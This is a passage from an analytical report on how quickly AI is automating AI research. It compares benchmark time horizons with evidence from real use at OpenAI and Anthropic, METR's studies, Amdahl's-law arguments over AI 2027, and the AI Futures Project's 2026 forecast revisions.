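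Despite AI's weak judgement, Greenblatt raised his probability of full automation of AI research by the end of 2028 from around 15% to slightly below 30% after seeing the new results on large software projects. He reasoned that fast progress on checkable work is evidence of greater general ability and could speed up the research that improves AI at everything else. He still thinks full automation will probably take longer, and he describes his guesses as unstable.

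The evidence so far fits a growing lag better than a short, fixed delay or a complete barrier. But the evidence that the lag is growing comes mostly from one researcher's experience and his guess about pretraining. METR's ratings show only that judgement has improved. If later models produce evaluations that METR's staff use, without an expert supplying the idea, that would be much stronger evidence that judgement is catching up than another doubling of the horizon on verifiable tasks.

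## Evidence from AI use in real research and engineering

Researchers can also study AI in actual work instead of on benchmarks. They can time people working with and without AI, record how often agents finish the jobs staff give them, or check whether a company's research has sped up. These measures can give very different results, because an agent that fails at most long tasks on its own may still save a researcher hours.

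### METR's developer trials

METR ran the best-known experiment of this kind in early 2025. It recruited 16 developers who had worked on their large open-source projects for an average of about five years. The developers supplied 246 real issues, which took about two hours each, and METR randomly assigned each issue to allow or forbid AI use. When AI was allowed, most developers used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

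The developers took 19% longer when they could use AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%). They had expected to save 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed they had saved 20%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% time horizon of about an hour on METR's benchmark at the time, which gave little reason to expect that AI would slow them down.

Even a fairly capable agent can slow a person down. Suppose a task takes a person t hours, the agent succeeds with probability p, and the person spends o hours instructing it, waiting and checking its work. If the person has to do the whole task after a failure, the average time is o + (1 − p)t, so the agent saves time only if o is less than pt. For a two-hour task, at the 38% pass rate that METR later measured on issues from this trial, that limit is about 46 minutes. The limit is lower if some of the work that passes the tests still needs repair.

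These results describe early 2025. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), newer models probably speed developers up materially. But METR no longer considers this trial design reliable, because some developers declined to take part or withheld some of their work. The true speed-up was therefore probably larger than the speed-up in the raw data.

A trial can miss most of the time AI saves if developers withhold tasks they don't want to risk doing without it. Suppose a developer has ten tasks of equal length, and AI saves 75% of the time on five of them and nothing on the others. The true saving is 37.5%. If the developer withholds four of the five tasks that AI speeds up, the trial contains only six tasks, and the measured saving is 12.5%.

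### Surveys and code counts as substitutes

Surveys are easier to run than trials, but developers in the 2025 trial misjudged the effect of AI by about 40 percentage points. METR (2026) notes that surveys have generally given higher estimates of productivity gains than experiments, though the size of the overestimate is unknown.

Counting code avoids this problem, but the added code may be worse or more verbose. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026) argues that this implies coding agents alone give its researchers an uplift of more than twofold, assuming that the new code is as good and as concise as the old. He presents this as his own opinion and notes that others at METR disagree.

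The conclusion depends on how well extra code can make up for a shortage of the other things research needs. Suppose coding took half of a researcher's time before AI. If research needs code and other work in fixed proportions, then even if AI cut coding time to zero, research output and the amount of useful code could only double. An eightfold rise in code would then mean that most of the new code was of little use, or that coding had taken at least seven eighths of the researcher's time before AI, not half.

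Extra code is more useful if researchers can substitute it for other work, for instance by trying ten ideas instead of thinking hard about which one to try. In a common economic model of this substitution, output is the square root of the product of code and other work, so eight times the code gives 2.8 times the output. If the new code takes twice as many lines to do the same thing, output only doubles. A reader replying to Kwa described a limit to this substitution, reporting that their team could test more product ideas than before but found good ones about as often.

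### OpenAI's records of its own research tasks

OpenAI has published more direct evidence from the jobs its research staff give to coding agents. In September 2026, it described how it measured the agents' success from January to July. An AI classifier judged whether the agents had succeeded, and OpenAI sorted the tasks by how long a person would probably take. It left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain and data points with fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users. OpenAI uses "researcher" to mean anyone in its research organization, including managers and people who build infrastructure.

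Success rates generally rose, but over the last six months, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours.

The November update reports how often agents succeeded on their own.

| Estimated human time | Success in March 2026 | Success in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The success rate of OpenAI's agents varied greatly with the kind of work. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports rates for August to October of 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. A Russian press account, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), also reports 72% for answering technical questions and 29% for building the environments in which OpenAI trains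 and tests models.

These real tasks are not a random sample of research work. Staff choose what to delegate, and high-level planning accounted for a minimal share of the agents' output. The rule about uncertain outcomes probably excludes choices of research direction, which take months to judge. The records therefore over-represent tasks with clear results, much as benchmarks do, and the success rate across all research work is probably lower than in these records.

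The classifier is another source of error. The Center for AI Safety's automatic judge became far too lenient on newer models, and if OpenAI's classifier drifted in the same way, it would exaggerate progress. OpenAI says that measures of task success are complex to develop and validate.

### Naam's comparison with the benchmark trend

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam uses this evidence to argue that benchmark forecasts are far too optimistic about AI research. He estimates that the 80% horizon on internal tasks is about 16 minutes at OpenAI and about nine minutes at Google, which published a similar chart with its Gemini 4 Argon model.

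Naam bases his benchmark estimates on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. Among the models METR has tested, each five-point increase in ECI went with about one doubling of the 80% horizon. Forecasters can use this relationship to estimate the horizon of a model METR hasn't tested. Naam finds that these estimates exceed the internal horizons 33-fold at OpenAI and 41-fold at Google, which implies benchmark horizons of roughly nine and six hours. The original AI 2027 scenario was too high by a factor of more than 100.

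If gaps of this size stayed constant, they would mean a delay of 20 or 21 months at a four-month doubling time, and Naam accepts that exponential growth would soon compensate for them. His more important claim is that the gap is widening. His evidence is that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than benchmark extrapolations predict.

The published success rates allow a rough check. The formula for the time horizon has two unknowns, the horizon h and the slope b, so success rates for two task lengths are enough to solve it. Taking 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the midpoints of OpenAI's two bands gives these results:

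| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5 months |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

The October figure happens to match Naam's, though he adjusted his upwards and had more of OpenAI's data. The 80% horizon has hardly grown, as he claims, but the 50% horizon has grown at about the pace of METR's benchmark. The two horizons grew at different rates because the odds of success rose more on the longer tasks, which lowered b from 0.69 to 0.46.

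Epoch AI measures ECI growth of 14 points a year, and OpenAI measures 16.4 on its own version of the index. At those rates, under the ECI rule, the benchmark horizon would have doubled 1.6 to 1.9 times over the same seven months. Based on the same four success rates, the gap factor k would then have grown by a factor of 1.2 to 1.4 at the 50% level and 2.4 to 2.9 at the 80% level.

The 80% result is also very sensitive to small changes in the data. If success on the longer tasks in October had been 32% instead of 35%, the 80% horizon would be 28 minutes and its doubling time about six months. The 50% horizon would barely change. Naam had success rates for shorter tasks, so his estimate is more reliable than this one, but it still has the same problem to some extent.

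### Do the measures match?

The two horizons that Naam compares cover different tasks, and they may also differ in whose time they measure. METR times outsiders, whereas OpenAI may be estimating times for its own researchers, who would need much less time. Naam puts this difference at up to tenfold. Dividing by METR's factor of 5 to 18 would reduce his ratios of 33 and 41 to between about 2 and 8. That range includes Greenblatt's estimate of 2 to 3 for internal company tasks and the sevenfold overstatement that METR found for code that maintainers reviewed.

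Some real requests are impossible for any worker to fulfil as written, because the instructions are ambiguous, the tools are broken or the goal is unachievable. These requests limit the success rate an agent can reach. If 15% of requests are impossible, an agent must complete 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. With b = 0.6, this shortens the measured 80% horizon almost fivefold, but the 50% horizon only 1.5-fold. Naam raised OpenAI's figure to allow for impossible requests and tool errors, and he reports that the uncertainty in this adjustment doesn't change his conclusions much. Employers still have to deal with vague requests, so removing them all would make the comparison fairer but the tasks less realistic.

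The trend is also harder to interpret because staff change what they ask agents to do. OpenAI saw researchers delegate more high-level and longer tasks over the year. Suppose agents' success rate rises from 40% to 70% on routine tasks and from 10% to 40% on difficult ones, while the share of routine tasks falls from 80% to 40%. Overall success then rises by only 18 points, from 34% to 52%, although agents improved by 30 points on both kinds of task. Sorting tasks by length removes only part of this effect, because two four-hour tasks can differ greatly in difficulty.

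The bias can also go the other way. Staff learn which jobs agents do well and may stop giving them the rest. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that such changes may explain part of the improvement since March. For example, agents succeed at 79% of tasks that involve monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involve writing code to run finished models. If a tenth of all tasks shifted from the second kind to the first, the average success rate would rise by more than five percentage points even if the agents had not improved. OpenAI would have to give its newest agents a fixed sample of old requests to find out which bias is larger.

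Google's data cover a single period, so they cannot show a trend. The evidence for a widening gap inside AI companies comes from one company over a few months and is clear only at a high success rate.

Success without help is also a stricter standard than most of these users need. A researcher may give an agent one line of instructions, look at the first attempt and then explain what was missing. OpenAI counts that explanation as an intervention, even if writing a full specification at the start would have taken longer. If people still intervened in half of the successful long tasks in October, the 35% that agents completed alone would imply a total success rate of about 70%, with or without help.

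This also explains how OpenAI could announce in September that it had an automated research intern, by which it means a system that can do well-defined tasks, including some that take a skilled researcher a few days. To meet this definition, the system only has to work under human direction. Forecasters need the unaided figure to estimate when a company could manage without its researchers, and the time researchers spend on each result to estimate how much faster they will work.

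### METR's study of Anthropic

METR tried to measure that acceleration for a whole company. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, its staff examined internal data at Anthropic, including benchmark scores of unreleased models, computing power used for training, efficiency gains and records of code. They also interviewed about 15 employees. In its report, quoted on the blog thezvi, METR concludes that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true factor were 1.3 or 3.

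The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the ECI. Since October 2025, scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Thomas, in *Claude aide Anthropic à développer ses prochains modèles*, explains the measure with an invented index that used to gain 15 points a year and now gains 30. He adds that the estimate varies with METR's choice of method by more than the interval suggests.

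Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave a factor of 1.7 in the technical document for its Haiku 5.5 model, and that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic has not released. According to thezvi, these internal models make it untenable to argue that Claude Mythos was a single jump and that the rate had not otherwise changed, though someone who looked only at public models could still do so.

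METR attributes about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, but is very uncertain about this estimate. If the other 20% would have happened anyway, AI made progress 1.6 to 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise have been. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration.

Part of the rise may have other explanations. Before METR's study, Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* pointed out that Anthropic had been behind on the ECI and might just have caught up. It also suggested that models might be acquiring general skills as agents, which would speed up progress on agentic benchmarks even if researchers worked no faster. Naam also thinks catching up explains much of the public record, and cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano in which greater spending and other inputs appear to account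 for much of the acceleration. METR accepts that causes other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025, and that Anthropic's growth before then may have been unusually slow.

Outsiders can't check most of METR's reasoning. Anthropic had the right to redact anything not public, and removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. In uncutnews.ch's German translation of the report, *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, METR concedes that the public must rely on its judgement far more than is ideal. Much of the hidden evidence also allowed several plausible interpretations, so seeing it might not have settled the matter.

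Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that details of what drives the speed-up are commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster. He agreed that AI was accelerating the company's research but found the effect hard to quantify.

According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR compared Anthropic's public risk report of August 2026 with a private version and other internal data. METR judged that the public report understated the acceleration in Anthropic's AI development, even though companies have an interest in exaggerating their progress.

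### The gap inside the measurement

The study still relies partly on benchmarks, because the index it uses consists of benchmark scores. METR says the index's focus on verifiable tasks is one reason it may have overestimated the acceleration. Researchers who measure progress this way can miss a growing difficulty gap.

Suppose benchmark horizons and horizons on real tasks both doubled three times a year before October 2025, which corresponds to 15 index points a year under the five-point rule. If the index then rises 1.9 times as fast, the benchmark horizon doubles 5.7 times a year. The horizon on real tasks might speed up equally, leaving k unchanged. It might also keep doubling three times a year, in which case k would grow more than sixfold in a year and progress on real work would not have accelerated. The index would look the same in both cases.

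The second case is extreme, and METR had other evidence. Interviews and surveys were consistent with a doubling of the pace, and METR lists signs that growth in the index has sometimes understated growth in real-world impact. But METR limited its conclusion to well-specified tasks and was less certain about broader, less clearly defined ones. Its capability update of 20 November uses judgement tasks to address what this index leaves out.

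The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that in informal Slack polls, users of Anthropic's most capable internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as without AI. That was twice what staff had reported a few months earlier with Mythos 5. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, because respondents put little effort into them and because one person's productivity gain is not the same as the company's.

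Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude "leads" an estimated 26% of the company's AI research and development work, up from under 1% in February. According to Infobae, Claude leads a task if it can complete most of the work from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. None of the work Anthropic measured ran fully autonomously. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, so its figures, like OpenAI's success rates, depend on an automatic judge.

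Anthropic's 26% is an estimated share of all research work, whereas OpenAI's 46% and 35% are agents' success rates on jobs that someone chose to give them, so the 26% can't be compared with them. Claude could lead a quarter of the work and still fail at many tasks that take a few hours if it did well mainly on the most common kinds of task.

### Short horizons and faster research

Agents can save a lot of time on tasks far longer than the 15-minute ones, the longest on which they succeed 80% of the time. They could therefore double a company's pace despite that limit, which would reconcile the findings from OpenAI and Anthropic that seem to conflict. The next table extends the earlier time formula to a six-hour task. The 35% rate of unaided success comes from OpenAI, and the other numbers are invented.

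| What happens | Share of tasks | Person's time |
|---|---|---|
| The agent succeeds alone | 35% | 0.5 hours to instruct and check |
| The agent succeeds after help | 35% | 1.5 hours |
| The agent fails and the person does the task | 30% | 6.5 hours |

The average is 2.65 hours, so the researcher gets through these tasks 2.3 times as fast. If help never rescued a failed attempt, the average would be 4.4 hours and the researcher would be only 1.4 times as fast. Much of the benefit therefore comes from tasks that the AI completes only with help, which count as failures when its time horizon is measured without help. The estimate is sensitive to checking time, which was one of the things that could make AI a burden in 2025. TechRadar notes that OpenAI's researchers still find mistakes in work that seems finished, and that these take considerable effort to correct.

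Anthropic's automation index, which puts Claude's share of the work at 26%, supports a similar conclusion. If that share took no human time and nothing else changed, staff would work 1.35 times as fast. To double their speed, AI would also have to help them do the remaining 74% about 1.5 times as fast. Anthropic employees likewise told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people and has so far made few fully autonomous contributions.

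Researchers can also run many agents at once. By October, OpenAI's agents were doing the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour days of work per researcher per calendar day, 11 times as much as in May. During peak use, two thirds of researchers ran four or more agents simultaneously. Low success rates matter less when the attempts run in the background, if someone can quickly recognize the good results. The median researcher used $2,400 worth of computing per day at OpenAI's public prices, so working this way saves staff time but is expensive.

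A company's research speeds up less than its staff do, because experiments also need computing power. Suppose progress depends equally on labour and computing power, so that it grows with the square root of each. A 2.3-fold uplift for every researcher would make the company's research only 1.5 times as fast, and making it 1.9 times as fast would require a 3.6-fold uplift. The 12-fold uplift in Anthropic's polls would make it 3.5 times as fast, well above METR's range. Either the employees overestimate their gains, or labour matters much less than this model assumes.

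Extensive use of agents does not guarantee acceleration on Anthropic's scale. OpenAI is one of the heaviest users of coding agents, but it reports that its models have gained 16.4 index points a year since August 2025, only about 1.2 times the 14 points a year that Epoch AI reports for leading models since late 2024. The two figures come from different sets of benchmarks, and OpenAI's models score higher on OpenAI's version of the index. OpenAI also paused some of its training for two weeks in the summer. Even with these caveats, the reported increase is not close to a doubling.

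In a review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) had already objected that the company overlooked the possibility of AI greatly speeding up research well before automating it completely. Naam's figures are good evidence that complete automation has not arrived, but they are consistent with a doubling in the pace of research that people still direct. The AI Futures Project therefore models uplift separately from the time horizon.

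People also still supply most of the ideas. Infobae reports that OpenAI's researchers credited people with every central idea they named for GPT-6 Astra, released in September. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released on 18 November, pretraining staff said they developed ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One credited it with key insights, and another had an idea that worked well only after Codex suggested a change. These contributions would not count as unaided successes, but they affect the development of ideas, the part of research on which the benchmarks provide the least information.

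## How the gap changes projections of research automation

Different assumptions about the gap can shift the projected date of the same milestone by more than ten years. A constant gap adds a fixed delay. If AI improves more slowly on real tasks than on benchmarks, the delay keeps growing. Tasks that people still do limit how much AI can speed up research.

### When horizons on real tasks grow more slowly

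If horizons double every four months on benchmark tasks and every eight months on real tasks, the gap factor k also doubles every eight months.

Naam's estimate for OpenAI in October 2026 is an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes on the company's own research tasks. Reaching METR's working month of 167 hours from there would take 9.3 doublings.

| Assumption about the 80% horizon | Months from October 2026 | Reaches 167 hours |
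|---|---|---|
| No gap: it starts at nine hours, as benchmarks imply, and doubles every 4 months | 17 | March 2028 |
| Constant gap: it starts at 16 minutes and doubles every 4 months | 37 | November 2029 |
| It starts at 16 minutes and doubles every 8 months for two years, then every 4 | 49 | November 2030 |
| It starts at 16 minutes and doubles every 8 months throughout | 74 | December 2032 |
| It starts at 16 minutes and doubles every 19 months | 176 | Mid-2041 |

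The constant gap delays the projected date by 20 months here, whatever the target, and permanently slower growth delays it by another 37. The delay from slower growth increases with the target, and would be 51 months for a horizon of one working year (2,000 hours).

The 19 months in the last row are the fragile estimate from OpenAI's success rates for March and October. The 50% horizon from the same data doubled about every five months and would reach a working month in the spring of 2029. The same data can therefore support a date in 2029 or in 2041, depending on how reliable the AI has to be. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who saw no rapid growth in the gap on internal company tasks in April 2026, would presumably choose a row near the top.

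If growth were permanently slower, k would exceed 20,000 by December 2032, and the benchmark horizon would be about 1,700 working years. Nobody could build or time such tasks, so forecasters would have become unable to measure the benchmark trend long before then.

A very high required horizon can have the same effect on a forecast as a growing gap. Lifland's requirement of about 125 years on the benchmark scale equals 1,500 working months. A forecaster could arrive at that figure by assuming that month-long real projects are enough and that k will reach 1,500 by the time AI can do them. If that forecaster also slowed the trend to allow for the gap, they would count it twice.

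### When some work stays with people

Amdahl's law, a formula from computer engineering, gives the speed-up of a whole job when only part of it gets faster:

speed-up = 1/((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the original working time that AI speeds up, and s is how many times faster that part becomes. Suppose a project takes 100 hours, and AI does 80 hours of the work ten times as fast. That part takes 8 hours and the rest still takes 20, so the project takes 28 hours and goes 3.6 times as fast. If AI did its part instantly, the project would take 20 hours and go 5 times as fast.

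| Share of the work that AI speeds up | Speed-up if that part goes 10 times as fast | Speed-up if that part takes no time |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 5 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 20 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 100 |

Benchmarks mostly help forecasters estimate s, the speedup on work AI can do, or identify which clear-cut tasks already belong in p, the share of work AI can do. The difficulty gap determines how much of the remaining work AI can take on. If p is 80% at a company, and models that complete longer benchmark tasks still can't do any new kinds of work there, the company can go at most five times as fast, however much AI speeds up that 80%.

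The formula assumes that a project needs a fixed amount of each task, but companies can do more of one task and less of another. If the 20 hours in the example go into deciding between designs, the team could build several designs and compare them. This would cut the deciding to 8 hours and add coding that would have taken a person 40 hours. AI does the extra coding in 4 hours and the original coding in 8, so the project takes 8 + 4 + 8 = 20 hours. The team has reached the supposed limit of a fivefold speedup, although its AI still works only ten times as fast as a person.

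AI can also add work. If someone in the original example has to spend 10 hours checking the AI's code, the project takes 38 hours and the speed-up falls from 3.6 to 2.6.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang found in 2026 that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%. If both figures held for the same teams and the formula applied, coding would have made up about 36% of the work behind a release. But releases may also have become larger, or much of the added code may have been of little use, so the figures don't establish why releases rose less than coding activity.

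### The dispute over Amdahl's law in AI 2027

*AI 2027* forecasts that AI will speed up research far more than fivefold. Steve Newman's *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* (2025) explains how much the scenario depends on this speedup after a superhuman coder arrives. For each later step, *AI 2027* estimates how long the work would take without AI help or more computing power, and how much AI would be speeding up research by then.

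| Step | Time without AI help | Speed-up at the start of the step | Time at that speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| From superhuman coder to an AI better than the best human AI researcher | 3.4 years | 5 | 8 months |
| From there to an AI vastly better than the best researcher | 19 years | 25 | 9 months |
| From there to an AI much better than the best person at every cognitive task | 95 years | 250 | 5 months |

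More than a century of work thus fits into less than two years. In the forecast, the speed also rises during each step, which shortens the time further. Research can go 25 times as fast only if at most 4% of the original work stays at its old pace, and 250 times as fast only if at most 0.4% does.

Newman doubted that so little would be left over. AI companies also collect and clean data, design evaluations, manage training runs and test for safety, and he expected some of this to be hard to automate. He gave the example of 200 activities that each take up at least 0.1% of the work. If AI gave no help with ten of them, research could go at most 100 times as fast.

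The forecasters had already answered one version of this objection by arguing that progress depends on the quality of experiments as well as the time they take. Suppose researchers spend half their time choosing experiments and half carrying them out, and AI helps only with choosing. If AI makes that step instant, researchers finish twice as many experiments, which is the limit under Amdahl's law. But if they also learn three times as much from each experiment, progress is six times as fast.

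Newman replied that this works for two factors but not for a process with many different activities, since even a brilliant choice of experiment doesn't remove the need to clean the data. He also expected AI to learn to choose experiments well long after it had learned to carry them out. A year later, Greenblatt reported that his own agents did months of engineering but chose badly between ideas, which fits that order.

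Greenblatt replied to Newman that a superhuman AI researcher, as the forecasters define the term, has to match or beat people at any task that would otherwise hold research back. No important research task would therefore be left for people once such an AI existed. Another reply added that the AIs would run 30 times as fast as people. Even if they were no better than people at Newman's ten activities, they would finish them in a thirtieth of the time, and the limit would rise from 100 to 3,000.

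In *Updates from Comments on "AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law"*, Newman withdrew the claim that Amdahl's law would limit progress once AI had reached each milestone, but added that he might now expect the milestones to take longer. The difficulty gap would then affect when AI reaches each milestone instead of how fast it progresses afterward. If an AI counts as a superhuman researcher only when it can do the task that is hardest for it, the date depends on the ability that improves most slowly, and extrapolating from well-measured abilities will give too early a date.

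Lifland's reply supports part of this. He expected AI to automate coding not much earlier than vaguer kinds of work, because a coding project of several months has few intermediate results that are easy to check. Newman took this to mean that a superhuman coder would have to be close to a general AI, so people would have to get that far without a superhuman coder's help. The forecasters' median estimates had allowed 30 to 75 months of progress between the saturation of RE-Bench and a superhuman coder.

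A shortage of computing power could still hold research back even if AI did all the work. One commenter thought better judgement could largely make up for this. The commenter guessed that the typical employee of an AI company gets about a tenth as much out of the same computing power as the best employee. If an AI exceeded the best employee by twice that gap, it would get 100 times as much out of it as the best employee does. But this assumes that the benefits of judgement keep growing far beyond the human range, where nobody has data.

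Newman also thought the forecasters should expect delays because complex projects usually take longer than planned. One AI 2027 author agreed that this was a reasonable criticism. Another answered that such caution would have made his past forecasts worse, since his median for general AI had moved from about 2060 to 2031 in three years. Newman granted that this was valid evidence against him, but he still suspected that recent progress had also revealed more of the remaining work, and he cited the gap between benchmark scores and practical use. By the end of the exchange, one of his two main disagreements with the forecast was over how fast AI would progress on messy tasks whose results are hard to check.

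### Uplift as an anchor

The AI Futures Project originally used METR's time horizon to decide how capable an automated coder must be. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead added two measures from real use (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). They called the time-horizon method's weaknesses huge because nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite one does.

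The first new measure is coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. These engineers deal with large codebases, vague requests and colleagues, so their uplift already reflects the difficulty gap, and a forecaster who uses it doesn't have to estimate k.

In the simplest version, the excess of uplift over 1 grows exponentially. If uplift is U now, its excess doubles every T months, and an automated coder corresponds to an uplift of A, the wait is:

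m = T × log₂((A − 1)/(U − 1))

Kokotajlo's medians were an uplift of 2, a doubling time of 5 months and a required uplift of 20. The uplift's excess over 1 has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. The table shows how the date changes with the initial uplift and the doubling time.

| Coding uplift in August 2026 | Source of the uplift figure | Doubling time of the excess | Uplift reaches 20 |
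|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Anthropic's staff survey of April 2026 | 5 months | September 2027 |
| 2 | Kokotajlo's median | 3.5 months | November 2027 |
| 2 | Kokotajlo's median | 5 months | May 2028 |
| 1.2 | Upper end of a METR developer study | 5 months | May 2029 |
| 1.04 | Lower end of the same study | 5 months | Spring 2030 |

Kokotajlo treats 1.04 as roughly a lower bound, because METR thought that developers who expected AI to help them had been less likely to take part. Even so, varying present uplift from 1.04 to 4 moves the date by more than two and a half years. Estimates of present uplift therefore matter about as much here as estimates of k do in a forecast from time horizons.

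The doubling time is based mostly on the uplift that Anthropic's employees reported, which rose from 1.25 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4 with Claude Mythos Preview seven months later. The excess over 1 grew twelvefold, from 0.25 to 3, which implies a doubling time of about two months. The forecasters lengthened this to 3.5 months because Mythos Preview was above Anthropic's long-run trend, and Kokotajlo lengthened it again out of respect for colleagues who thought growth was slower.

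Kokotajlo argued that exaggeration by employees would affect the growth rate only if they had begun to exaggerate more. That is true if employees always overstate the excess by the same factor. But the two surveys differed in more than the model. The first figure was the median among 30 of the heaviest users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and the second was a geometric mean. In METR's 2025 trial, developers misjudged even whether AI had saved them time, which is another reason to treat both figures cautiously.

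Amdahl's law also limits how far uplift can be extrapolated. An uplift of 2 requires AI to take over at least half of the original coding time, and an uplift of 20 requires at least 95%. The tasks that engineers hand over first are probably the easiest. If AI stayed unable to help with a tenth of coding, uplift could never exceed 10, though its growth from 1.25 to 4 might have looked much the same as it would without that limit. The full model excludes this outcome by assuming that the share of coding tasks AI can do follows an S-curve that eventually passes 100%, because the forecasters think it unrealistic that people would always stay better at some important coding task. That assumption is reasonable for the distant future, but the date of full automation depends on how long AI takes to learn the last few percent of tasks.

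### Revenue as an anchor

The second measure is the annual revenue of the leading AI company. Customers keep paying for AI only if they find it useful, so revenue also reflects real work. Revenue had grown about tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The forecasters extended that relationship and guessed how much revenue a company would have when it first built an automated coder.

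If a company's revenue grew tenfold a year, it would reach 30 times today's level in 18 months. At sixfold growth it would take 23 months, and at threefold growth 37. The forecasters' median estimates of current annual growth were between fivefold and sevenfold because they expected the tenfold pace to slow soon.

Revenue measures coding ability less directly than uplift does. It can rise without any improvement in a company's models if the company devotes more of its chips to customers or increases its profit margins. It can also rise through sales for uses other than coding, such as help with letters or homework. Because customers take time to adopt new tools, revenue may keep growing for years after abilities stop improving, or lag behind sudden improvements.

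All three measures gave similar dates for the automated coder, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. Their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between separate research groups would be, because the same people chose the parameters for all three and acknowledged that they might have unconsciously leaned towards their existing views. Lifland had also seen results from the simple uplift model before he set his parameters for it.

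Lifland and Halstead then adjusted the model's output for factors it leaves out. Lifland moved his forecast later to allow for unknown mistakes in the model and shortages of training data. Halstead thought that AI's poor judgement or unreliable conduct might become the obstacle to automated coding, in which case uplift would grow more slowly than before. He lowered his probability of an automated coder by January 2030 from the model's 70% to 60%. As evidence for faster progress, he cited unpublished results from P-Zero Research, a new evaluation group, in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts in research taste. But the tasks were verifiable, so the result is weak evidence about choices that take months to judge.

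### How the forecasts moved during 2026

The Project moved its forecasts earlier three times in 2026, each time for different reasons. Since August, it has made them on the assumption that AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible.

| Published | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
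| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | End of 2028 | About 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

The April change came mainly from benchmarks. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that the forecasters had adopted METR's newer task suite and added recent models. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Over ten doublings, Kokotajlo's change shortens his projection by 15 months. Impressed by one model, Claude Opus 4.6, he also lowered the 80% horizon he required of an automated coder from three years to one. This amounts to a smaller allowance for the difficulty gap, and it shortens his projection by another six months.

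In August the forecasts moved only slightly earlier. The AI Futures Project also repeated its comparison of events with the AI 2027 scenario and found that progress was at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace. At 75% of that pace, the automated coder would arrive in mid-2027. Kokotajlo also considered a pace of 60%, at which it would arrive in early 2028.

The November change was much larger. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. They define this roughly as the point at which a company would choose automated researchers alone over the world's best human researchers without AI. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

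Their main reason was METR's study of Anthropic. They converted the study's results to a 1.7-fold speed-up caused by AI, since a doubled pace with 80% of the acceleration due to AI gives 2^0.8, or about 1.7. In August, even the most aggressive version of the model, Kokotajlo's, had given a chance below 4% of such a speed-up by November. The AI 2027 scenario reached that speed-up five months later.

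METR's range of 1.3 to 3 matters a great deal because the same conversion gives a speed-up of 1.2 at the low end and 2.4 at the high end, and 1.2 would have been far less surprising. The estimate also comes largely from an index of benchmark scores, so using it introduces the difficulty gap into a forecast that had begun to rely on real use.

Several methods led to the new dates.

| Method | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
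|---|---|
| Keep only those runs of the full model with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |
| Extend the recent growth of AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift per index point | July or December 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how far it has automated its research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extend the uplift that employees report | Mid-2028 |

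The methods share much of their evidence. Three depend on employees' reports, Anthropic's own ratings or METR's finding about Anthropic. The February 2027 date also moves later if the runs must show a speed-up of only 1.2 in May 2026, because they then imply slower growth. In their update, Lifland and colleagues called the analysis of why the old model had been wrong highly preliminary, and they published it quickly because they considered the matter urgent.

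### Whether the acceleration sustains itself

The November forecast partly depends on whether faster research leads to still faster research. Better AI speeds up the search for improvements, but improvements also become harder to find. Progress accelerates by itself only if the speedup outweighs the added difficulty.

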